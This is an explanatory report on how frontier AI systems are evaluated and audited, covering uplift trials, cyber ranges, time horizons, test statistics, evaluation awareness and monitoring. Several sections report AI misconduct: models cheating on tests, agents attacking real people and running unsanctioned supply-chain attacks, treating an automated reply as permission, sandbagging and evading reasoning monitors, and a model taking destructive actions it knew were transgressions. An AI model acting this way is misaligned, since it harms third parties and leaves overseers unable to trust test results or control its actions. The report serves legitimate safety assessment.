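A randomised trial can measure uplift, which is how much AI adds to what people could do without it. Between June and August 2025, Hong and colleagues gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had no teachers or written protocols and had to choose their own materials from an inventory. The models ran without safety classifiers, which detect and block dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

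The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing all three core stages. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so, a difference that chance could easily explain. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. When the researchers pooled the evidence afterwards, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62).

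Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the AI group led in growing cells by 79.7% to 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. If the main outcome had not been registered in advance, researchers could have chosen it after seeing the data and presented this result as the finding.

The null result is evidence that mid-2025 chatbots did not enable most untrained people to make viruses competently within eight weeks, but it doesn't show that the chatbots made no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but so few people succeeded in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Participants may also have used the models poorly. They had four hours of training, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Current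 models are much stronger than those in the trial, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their estimate as a worst case.

Even a positive result would have shown only that AI caused more novices to finish these stages, because the trial excluded obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the stages into one project. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a December 2025 press release from the UK's science department (DSIT), claimed that AI was helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work previously out of their reach. Hong and colleagues' results support the milder claim that AI probably helps somewhat, and helps more with the early steps than with finishing.

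### Attacks on simulated networks

AISI's cyber ranges are simulated computer networks where a model must link many steps into a complete attack. In "The Last Ones", which imitates a company's network, a complete attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts with 100 million tokens each, and it averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Counting steps can show that a model is close to completing the attack even if it never does.

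A 30% success rate is also more worrying than it sounds, because an attacker can try again. If attempts were independent and nobody noticed the failures, five attempts would give about an 83% chance of at least one success. But the range had no defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alerts. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

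AISI then spent five months building "Zero Energy", a more secure network in which it planted no route of attack. It expected no model released in 2026 to succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In results published on 1 December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI gave the models only a goal, and that they ran their own experiments and built tools to reach it.

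These successes show that both Astra models can take over a small, well-secured network without human help or a planted weakness, but not that they could have got in from outside. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a set-up error let the models start further inside the network than AISI had intended, though still without login details. Automated protection was running, but no security team was watching. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre therefore cautioned that the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any secure organisation or evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

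Sol's failures are good evidence that it is weaker than the Astra models at this kind of attack. But AISI did not measure how much any of the models could help a human attacker, so the failures give little reason to think Sol is safe in the hands of a skilled criminal.

### The length of tasks a model can complete

METR's time horizon measures a model's ability by how long tasks take people. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR records how often the model completes each task and estimates the task length at which it would succeed half the time. The model may work much faster or slower than a person, so a horizon of eight hours doesn't mean it can run for eight hours.

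The calculation uses the same S-shaped curve as the capability index. In simplified form,

P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)),

where t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is 8 hours and β is 1. The model would then complete 88% of two-hour tasks and 12% of 32-hour tasks. It would reach 80% reliability only on tasks of about three hours, which is the more useful figure for someone who can't check all its work.

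A short time horizon can support a claim that a model is not yet dangerous in a particular way. METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. Even the top of that range is less than a working day, and the model fitted the existing trend, so METR judged it a low-risk improvement for AI research automation and rogue replication. A long horizon shows that a model can handle long software tasks with clear goals, but it is weaker evidence that the model could run a research project, where much of the work is deciding what to do.

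### How one scoring rule changed an estimate 24-fold

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

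| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator drops those attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The horizon is the task length at which the success rate falls to 50%, so the rule for counting cheating on the longest tasks can change it substantially.

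Each rule depends on an assumption about what would have happened without the cheating. Counting cheating as failure assumes the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, which probably underestimates its ability. Counting it as success gives credit for a skill that few customers want but that may matter a great deal to an assessor worried about models escaping their restrictions. Dropping the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, which explains the very wide confidence interval.

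METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded from the long-term trend, and from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. That conclusion is reasonable, but it relied partly on the developer's own results, and less on the independent test than readers might assume from its precise-looking numbers.

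Sol is not the only model that cheats. The Decoder reports that all five models in a set of AISI hacking tests cheated, in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. Evaluators can reduce cheating by fixing bugs in the tests and stating the rules clearly, since METR thinks the wording of instructions affects how often models cheat. They also need to read the records of each run, because an automatic scorer may accept a correct answer without detecting that the model cheated to get it.

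### How often does a model misbehave?

The tests described so far measure capability. To test propensity, evaluators build a situation in which nobody asks for a harmful act but the model could still commit one, then run the test many times and count how often the model does so. They must also decide what counts, since counting every forbidden action the model starts will give a different rate from counting only those it completes.

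AISI based its September 2026 test of GPT-6 Astra on real incidents, including one from its own testing. AISI disclosed that it had run a single hacking challenge 122 times with several models, and that in 10 of those runs agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations over the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a new test in which an agent was instructed only to complete a cyber evaluation. AISI wanted to know whether the agent would go further and carry out a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target by tampering with software the target relies on. Language models simulated the whole environment, including the internet, so the agent could do no real damage.

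Astra carried out such an attack in 29.2% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, while GPT-5.5 never did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally carried out the attack. It often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

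The evaluators chose that reply. The rate might have been much lower if a person had answered "no", so a developer could make sure that its agents get a clear answer when they ask. The simulation may also have affected the rate, because a model may behave differently if it notices the simulation.

OpenAI, by contrast, says its own alignment evaluations overall show that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. In one simulation, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, OpenAI recorded 34 serious flags for Astra across 54,218 tasks, against 73 for Sol. Astra also did better in OpenAI's test based on the Hugging Face break-in.

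Both sets of results can be correct, because a model's overall rate of misbehaviour depends on the situations it encounters. The overall rate is the average of the rates in each situation, weighted by how often that situation occurs. Suppose that one task in 10,000 resembles AISI's scenario and that the simulated rate of 29.2% holds in real use. Those tasks would then produce about 29 supply-chain attacks in every million tasks overall. An average over ordinary office work could easily miss these attacks, though each one might be serious. Nobody knows how often each situation occurs in real use, so an assessor shouldn't quote 29.2% as Astra's general rate of misbehaviour.

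Comparing models within AISI's scenario is more informative, because they all faced the same kind of situation. A high rate also shows that the behaviour exists and needs a remedy, but a rate of zero shows much less. OpenAI acknowledges in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. AISI's method has a similar gap, since scenarios based on past incidents can't reveal a kind of failure that no model has shown before.

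### Tests with safeguards off and on

AISI tested Astra with its cyber classifiers switched off in the supply-chain scenarios and Zero Energy. Results with safeguards off show what could happen if someone bypassed the safeguards or stole the model, or if a developer ran it internally without them, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face break-in. They don't show what a customer can do with the public product, a limit that AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states explicitly.

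Tests run with safeguards on show how the product behaves, but they can miss dangerous abilities that a determined attacker could reach by bypassing those safeguards. Evaluators therefore attack the safeguards separately. One measure is how long experts need to find a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting round a model's safety rules. DSIT reported that this time rose roughly 40-fold between two generations of models, from minutes to several hours, but that every system AISI had tested remained vulnerable.

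Several hours of expert work is encouraging only if each attacker has to repeat it. Once someone publishes a jailbreak, others can copy it in seconds until the developer blocks it. The measured time also reflects only the methods the attackers used, and better methods could shorten it. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

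An assessor needs both kinds of result to estimate risk. Suppose one in 20 would-be attackers can defeat the filters, and the unprotected model would give each one who does a 30% chance of a successful attack. About 1.5% of would-be attackers would then succeed through the product. If someone stole the model, the filters would no longer matter and the figure would be 30%.

A model can take harmful actions that nobody requested, so filters against malicious users are not enough. OpenAI accepts that a model as capable as Astra needs safeguards against both malicious use and unrequested harmful actions. Evaluators test safeguards against unrequested actions by checking whether monitoring would catch a misbehaving agent. OpenAI instructed Astra-class models to evade the monitors that read their written reasoning and found that they could do so under some conditions. This shows that the monitors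 can fail, but not that the models would try to evade them without instructions.

For a model with downloadable weights, the important test is whether a safeguard survives further training by users. In October 2026, AISI assessed the removal of dangerous material from training data as a safeguard for protein models. It found the method effective and selective, but not necessarily durable under further training.

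### Are the tests too artificial?

Critics object that tests tend to leave out the defenders, incomplete information and consequences that real attackers face, and evaluators largely agree. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, justified building ranges on the grounds that short hacking puzzles lack realism, complexity and defensive monitoring. AISI then added stronger defences in Zero Energy, and it plans to correct the set-up error and test models from both outside and inside the network. Irregular tests models on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra succeeded on 39% of hard challenges, against 17% for Sol, and that neither solved any in the top tier.

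The biology trial is the best evidence that more realistic testing can change a conclusion. Models had outperformed experts on written biology tests, but they gave novices at most a modest advantage in the lab. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts may ask better questions and notice wrong answers, and that some manual skills may be easier to learn from a demonstration than from text.

An artificial test can also make a model look less dangerous than it is. Zero Energy had no security team, which made the attack easier, but the model had no human partner, which may have made it harder. The National Cyber Security Centre also thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Assessors should therefore ask whether each unrealistic feature makes the model look more or less dangerous, and by how much.

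Realistic tests take longer, and models improve in the meantime. Hong and colleagues published their results almost six months after the last session, by which time developers had released newer models. Realistic tests can also be dangerous, as AISI found when agents with access to the live internet acted against real people. A full simulation removes that danger, but it may also give a model more clues that its environment isn't real.

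## How much can passed tests prove about a learned system?

Suppose a developer puts a model into 10,000 situations where it could do serious damage, and it never does any. Whether the danger is negligible depends on how often people will use the model, how closely the tests resemble that use, and whether the model behaves the same way when it can tell that someone is testing it.

### The rule of three

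Let p be the chance that the model fails in any one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of getting through n of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians look for the p at which such a record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

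After 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000, which still allows about 300,000 failures in a billion uses. To lower the bound to one failure in a billion uses, the developer would need 3 billion tests without a failure, which would take about 95 years at one test a second.

The bound is a pessimistic limit rather than a forecast, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such bounds compounds the pessimism. A Bayesian analyst starts from a prior, which describes how likely each failure rate seemed before the tests. If all rates seemed equally likely, the expected rate after n clean trials is 1/(n + 2), which for 10,000 trials is about 100,000 failures in a billion uses. Another common "neutral" prior gives about 50,000. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* notes that neutral priors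 can conflict in this way and recommends using a prior that reflects existing knowledge. For a new kind of AI system, though, much of the disagreement is about what is already known.

The bound also holds only if the trials are independent. A developer may write 100 scenarios and run each one 100 times with small changes. If failure depends mainly on the scenario, those 10,000 runs provide little more evidence than 100 independent trials, and the bound rises from 0.03% towards 3%.

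Testing works well when occasional failures are tolerable. A hospital that can accept one wrong booking in 1,000 needs only about 3,000 tests with no failures. Testing becomes difficult when a harm is so serious that even one occurrence in a million uses would be too many.

### What engineers learned from aircraft software

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its average time to failure would be about 10 billion hours. Waiting for a single failure would take more than a million years with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. They also examined a shortcut, in which engineers fix each fault they find and extrapolate the improvement. For one program, the trend implied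 that engineers would have to remove 23 faults, and that the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion with a simpler formula. If an observer starts with no opinion and watches software run for t₀ hours without failure, the chance that it will run for another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, the software has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and about a 0.1% chance of lasting another million. Claiming more requires strong evidence from elsewhere, such as a record of similar products or a trusted development method. They found that such evidence helps, but not by the several orders of magnitude required.

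The statistics treat software as a black box, so they apply to a neural network as well as to a flight controller. Some practical obstacles have shrunk, since a developer can run millions of short conversations quickly. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and found that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubts were now about whether engineers could trust the test software and its pass-or-fail decisions.

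Long agent tasks are still expensive. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's hardened network cost $168. At that price, the 3 million failure-free runs needed to show a failure rate below one in a million would cost about $500 million.

Repairs also weaken earlier test evidence more in a learned system. Littlewood and Strigini warned that even in ordinary software, a fix can introduce a new fault, and only another long period without failure can show that it hasn't. An engineer who changes one line of code can at least trace what else depends on it, but retraining a model may change its behaviour in ways nobody is checking for, so the tests it passed before lose much of their value.

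### Why learned systems are harder to test

Butler and Finelli could define failure exactly, because software is "either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification". No specification lists every harmful answer a chatbot might give, so a person or another model has to grade the results. Suppose the grader detects only 60% of the real failures. The rule of three then limits only the rate of detected failures, and the upper limit on the true rate rises from 3 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000.

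Using a failure rate also means assuming that inputs arrive more or less at random, but attackers choose their inputs. If one request in a million gets past a model's safeguards, ordinary customers will rarely send it, but an attacker can search for it and use it repeatedly. An assessor can therefore learn more from how many hours experts need to find a jailbreak than from the 3/n bound.

Distribution shift means that a system meets different situations in use than in its tests or training. Suppose an agent comes across someone else's password in one test out of 1,000. A set of 10,000 tests then contains ten such cases, and passing all ten shows only that the agent's failure rate in those cases is below about 26%. If customers use the agent to manage computer networks, where 2% of tasks involve a stray password, its overall failure rate could be about 0.5%, or 17 times the bound that the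 10,000 tests seemed to support.

Assessors can't safely assume that a system will handle untested inputs the way it handled similar tested ones. A bridge that holds ten tonnes will hold nine, but Littlewood and Strigini explain that software failures come from particular and unobvious combinations of events. РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026) quotes OpenAI as wanting models to behave as intended "across far more situations than we can ever test".

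Every copy of a model also has the same weights, so all copies share the same faults. Adding a second model as a checker helps less than one might expect, because some requests are hard for any model. If two models each miss one dangerous request in 1,000, independently of each other, both will miss the same request once in a million. But suppose one request in 500 is hard, each model independently misses half of the hard ones, and neither misses anything else. Each still misses one in 1,000, but both now miss the same request once in 2,000, which is 500 times as often. Littlewood and Strigini made this argument about programs that separate teams had written for the same job, and experiments at the time supported it.

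### When a model recognises the test

A flight controller behaves the same way on a test bench as in the air if it receives the same inputs, but a frontier model may recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and may change its behaviour as a result.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability by showing 12 models records of tests and of real use and asking which was which. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did better than its predecessors. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports that two human reviewers scored 0.996 on agent tasks in an earlier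 study, which used different records, so those tests, at least, were not hard to spot.

Li and colleagues regard their scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice without a prompt, provided it answers honestly. The suspicions a model writes down unprompted give a lower limit, because it may notice a test without mentioning it. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI study that compared how six models behaved in a test of whether they respected warnings and in similar real coding work. Depending on the model, the written reasoning included a mention of a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of real tasks.

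All six models did worse in the test than in real cases, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, although one might expect the opposite. What they thought the test was for seems to have mattered more than whether they noticed they were being tested. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it concerned warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they took it for a test of resistance to malicious instructions. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, and six models from one company are a small sample.

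Other models have shown the opposite pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to behave unusually well after it recognised a test, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites another study in which models' behaviour changed little when they said they were in a test. Assessors therefore have no standard way to correct for test recognition. *A Calibrated Instrument* also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to judge a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

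A model might also deliberately underperform, or "sandbag", on a capability test, either because a person told it to or by its own choice. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic considers both possible. This is another reason to treat a low score as only a lower bound on ability.

### How a clean result loses weight

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favours one explanation over another. When a model passes every test, the ratio is the chance that a safe model would pass them all divided by the chance that an unsafe model would. An assessor multiplies their earlier odds that the model is safe by this ratio to get the new odds.

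Suppose an assessor thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A safe model never takes a certain harmful action, while an unsafe one takes it in 2% of the situations that allow it. The assessor tests the model in 200 such situations, and it never takes the action. A safe model would always produce this result, and an unsafe one would produce it with probability 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 1.8%. The result is therefore about 57 times as likely if the model is safe, which raises the assessor's confidence that it is safe from 50% to 98%.

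Now suppose an unsafe model recognises the test in a fraction r of the runs and behaves well in those runs. Its rate of harmful action in tests falls to 0.02(1 − r), and the ratio becomes 1/(1 − 0.02(1 − r))²⁰⁰.

| Runs in which an unsafe model recognises the test | Likelihood ratio | Confidence that the model is safe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57 | 98% |
| 57.0% | 5.6 | 85% |
| 83.7% | 1.9 | 66% |
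| All | 1 | 50% |

The two middle rows use the lowest and highest rates from OpenAI's study only as an illustration. A clean result becomes weaker evidence in this way only if recognizing the test makes an unsafe model behave better, and those models mostly did worse in the test.

If the model recognizes tests independently in each run, extra tests can make up for it. At a recognition rate of 83.7%, about 1,240 clean runs would restore the ratio to 57. But the model might detect something that all the tests have in common. If there is a chance q that an unsafe model would recognize the whole set as tests, the ratio can't exceed 1/q. With q at 50%, the assessor's confidence can't rise above 67%, even after a million clean tests. Making the tests more realistic would then help far more than running more of them.

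The starting odds also matter. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that there is "pretty strong evidence" that current AI systems don't game their tasks for long-term goals. An assessor who finds this persuasive might start at 90% confidence, and even a ratio of 1.9 would then raise it to about 95%. This is defensible, but nearly all of the confidence would come from evidence other than the test.

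Developers are trying to make it harder for models to recognize tests. Anthropic now bases some test scenarios on real internal records, but according to Business Standard, it accepts that its measures of evaluation awareness are imperfect and that other lines of argument are still necessary. OpenAI gives AI agents computing time to search its models for failures. Infobae reports that these searches have found models using other people's credentials and fabricating records. The searches can expose faults that fixed tests miss, but according to РБК-Украина, their results don't show how often the faults occur in real use.

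### Reading a model's internal states

Interpretability is the attempt to understand a model from the activity inside its network. It offers a way to detect evaluation awareness that doesn't appear in the model's written output, and sometimes to find out whether that awareness affects the model's behavior.

Anthropic found that internal patterns associated with concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" grew stronger as it trained Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed these patterns, the model mentioned tests much less often and, in some cases, misbehaved more. But Transformer reports that it still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. This suggests that recognising tests explained only part of its improvement, which an assessor could not have learned from the test scores alone.

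Similar experiments on a later model are harder to interpret. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing such patterns modestly increased cooperation with misuse. The model may be less careful with real users than with testers. Or it may detect misuse partly by checking whether a request is genuine, in which case the experiment removed a useful habit that the model would also have in real use.

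Interpretability can also distinguish a mistake from a knowing violation. When Claude Mythos 5 took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, Anthropic found signs inside the network that the model represented those actions as transgressions while taking them. Better instructions might prevent a mistake, but they probably won't be enough if the model already represents the action as breaking a rule.

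The most convincing demonstrations use models with a known flaw. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes work by Hua and colleagues (2025), who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. Because they had created the difference, they could check that the adjustment removed it. A flaw that arises by accident in ordinary training may be harder to find.

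None of these methods can yet certify that a model has no hidden tendency. If a detector finds nothing, the tendency may be absent, or the model may represent it in a way that nobody has learned to read. To estimate how likely the second possibility is, researchers would need to know what share of such tendencies their methods miss, but they can't count the ones they have never found. Li and colleagues also point out that outsiders can't use these methods on models whose internals they can't access.

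### Monitoring written reasoning

A model's chain of thought is easier to read than its internal activity. Wijk and colleagues used the chain of thought of OpenAI's agents to discover why they had attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.8's written reasoning was a good reflection of what the model went on to do.

A plan to cheat, if a monitor finds one, is strong evidence of a problem. Finding no plan is weaker evidence of safety, because a model may not write down everything that affects its behaviour. How much weaker depends on the model, and in September 2026 OpenAI reported a change for the worse.

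OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra stated that the model's "monitorability has decreased" relative to GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed it to avoid detection in tests, it could underperform on purpose without the monitors noticing. According to The Stack, the model card describes a "substantial decrease" from earlier models.

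OpenAI drew these findings largely from tests in which it had told the model to avoid detection. OpenAI found no sign of Astra hiding messages in unrelated-looking text, so it thought the problem might be mostly confined to tasks that need little reasoning. This fits METR's observation in the spring that the most advanced models had to reason in ordinary language to solve hard problems.

The trend toward reasoning that models don't write down matters more than how much of it one model does. Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more of its work without writing anything down. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and extending it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Gizmodo notes that a year earlier, OpenAI researchers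 had helped write a paper that called reasoning monitoring valuable but "fragile". OpenAI now says that Astra's results underline the need for auditing methods that look beyond the chain of thought.

Auditors can still use a model's written reasoning, but for each model they need new evidence that the monitors can catch what they are meant to catch. An auditor who approved Sol partly because its reasoning was easy to monitor should not carry that approval over to Astra.

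### Formal verification

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system has a stated property for every input the proof covers. The rule of three doesn't apply to a property proved this way, because the proof doesn't rely on a sample.

Littlewood and Strigini saw two problems with proofs. People and software make errors in them, though better tools can reduce these. More fundamentally, a proof concerns a formal description of a system and its surroundings, which may leave out something that matters. In 2011 they added that nobody was collecting evidence on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler argued that formal verification is tractable only when engineers design a system with it in mind, a point that applies especially to neural networks.

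Nobody designed a frontier model that way. Researchers have proved narrow properties of much smaller networks, such as that sufficiently small changes to a particular picture won't alter the label a network gives it. But to prove that a model never helps anyone commit fraud, someone would first have to define fraud, help and the range of possible conversations mathematically. No developer has published such a proof for a frontier model, and the lack of these definitions may be a bigger obstacle than the size of the network.

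Proof is more promising for the conventional software around a model. A developer could prove that a small payment-control program never releases more than $500 without a person's approval, whatever the model outputs. An auditor could then rely on that limit without predicting the model's behaviour. The proof wouldn't cover an employee who approves everything, or a second route to the bank account that the formal description left out. The agents in the Hugging Face incident reached one another through shared infrastructure that their isolation was supposed to rule out, and a formal description could miss a similar route.

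### Aircraft, drugs and surgeons are not proved safe either

Society approves aircraft, drugs and human professionals without proof, and proof is the wrong standard for AI systems too. But aircraft, drugs and professionals each come with other protections, and an assessor has to check whether AI systems also have them.

Regulators require some critical aircraft equipment to fail less than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even this rate leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Yet regulators certify the equipment's software without demonstrating that it meets the requirement, relying largely on good development practice. Some engineers argue that this is acceptable because testing for such a low rate is impossible, but Littlewood and Strigini think it encourages more confidence than the evidence supports.

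Aircraft makers have other grounds for confidence. They can change trusted designs in small steps, keep critical parts simple, and build on experience with similar products. Frontier AI developers can rely on these much less, since they replace models within months and each new model may have abilities that the last one lacked. Even a long record without serious failures doesn't rule one out. America's Bell telephone exchanges reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

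Drugs are a closer match in one respect, because regulators approve them on limited samples and expect to learn more afterwards. Aronson explains in *When I use a word . . . Medical powers of three* that a side effect doctors never see in 1,000 patients could still affect up to 0.3% of patients, or 3,000 in a million. Staged release and later monitoring make sense for AI for the same reason. METR (2026) was more confident in its review of Claude Opus 4.6 because the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident.

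Unlike a drug in a clinical trial, an AI system may be able to detect that it is being tested, and its developers may change it every few months. Most of a drug's side effects fall on patients who agreed to take it, and doctors can stop the treatment when the first cases appear. However, an AI system that helps someone attack a power grid could harm millions of people who never used it, before monitoring produces any useful statistics.

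The comparison with human professionals is the most favourable to AI, because a system that makes fewer mistakes than people do could save lives long before anyone can prove it safe. Littlewood and Strigini gave the example of robotic surgery, where even a moderately dependable machine might reduce the risk. Surgeons can't prove their safety from clean records either. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* applied the rule of three to surgeons who claimed to have had no deaths. By that rule, 300 operations without a death are compatible with a death rate of up to 1%.

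People also know when they are taking an exam. A learner may drive more carefully with an examiner in the car. The test still shows that the learner can drive, but it is weaker evidence of how they will drive late at night with friends. Society relies on long experience of other drivers, on police and insurers, and on the driver's own fear of a crash to fill that gap. Auditors have no comparable record of systems like a new model, and the model can't lose a licence or go to prison, though its developer can face penalties.

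The comparison also fails when a model is used at scale. Suppose a country has 10,000 medical advisers, and each independently has a 1% chance of a dangerous blind spot. About 100 will have it, and colleagues may notice when their advice differs. If copies of one model with the same 1% chance replaced them all, the expected number of faulty advisers would still be 100, but there would be a 99% chance that none had the blind spot and a 1% chance that all 10,000 did, leaving no colleague to disagree. A single clinic could reasonably prefer the model if it made fewer mistakes overall, but a health regulator would also have to plan for every clinic making the same mistake at once.

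## What access does an auditor need?

An auditor who sees only a model's answers can count its failures, but can't tell whether a model that passes is safe or behaved well only because it recognised the test. To find out, the auditor also needs access to evidence such as the model's written reasoning or the activity inside its network. The access needed depends on the question, and the developer usually decides what to grant.

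### What each kind of access can answer

| Access | A question it can help answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | How often does the system fail on these tasks? | How it handles tasks nobody tried |
| Written reasoning | Did the model fail, refuse or hold back? | Influences that it didn't write down |
| A version without safeguards | What could an attacker do after getting past the filters? | How the public product behaves |
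| Weights and internal states | Is there a hidden trigger, or a sign that the model recognised the test? | Tendencies that nobody can yet read |
| Training data | What could the model have learned, including the answers to tests? | What it did learn |
| Logs of real use | What have agents done in real work? | Anything the company didn't record |
| Internal documents | Did the company follow its own rules? | Anything staff avoided writing down |
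| Staff interviews | Who knew about a problem, and could they stop a release? | How the model behaves |
| Computing records | Is there a model the company hasn't mentioned? | What that model can do |

Evaluators call access black-box when it covers only a model's outputs, even if those include written reasoning. Grey-box access adds some internal information, and white-box access covers the full model. An evaluator also needs time and information about the model, which *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates from these degrees of model access.

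A small amount of grey-box access can greatly reduce the testing needed. A language model produces text one token at a time, and at each step it calculates a probability for every possible token. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of answering a request with one particular dangerous instruction. An evaluator who could only collect answers would need almost a million of them to estimate that chance to within 20%. With access to the probabilities, the evaluator could instead multiply those of the instruction's tokens, say 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.1, to get 1 in 10,000. This works only for wording the evaluator has thought of, and a model could give the same instruction in many other words.

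An auditor can use computing records to check whether a company has trained a large model it hasn't disclosed. Suppose the company has 100,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second. Together they would need about 29 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, the amount of training computation at which California's law applies. If the auditor can account for all but a month of the chips' time, the company could still have trained another large model in that month.

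One kind of access rarely makes up for the lack of another. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour. Evaluators with white-box access have a reasonable chance of finding one, but those with black-box access would find it very hard, even with the whole training dataset. Similarly, access to documents helps little if evaluators don't have time to read them.

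### The argument against black-box audits

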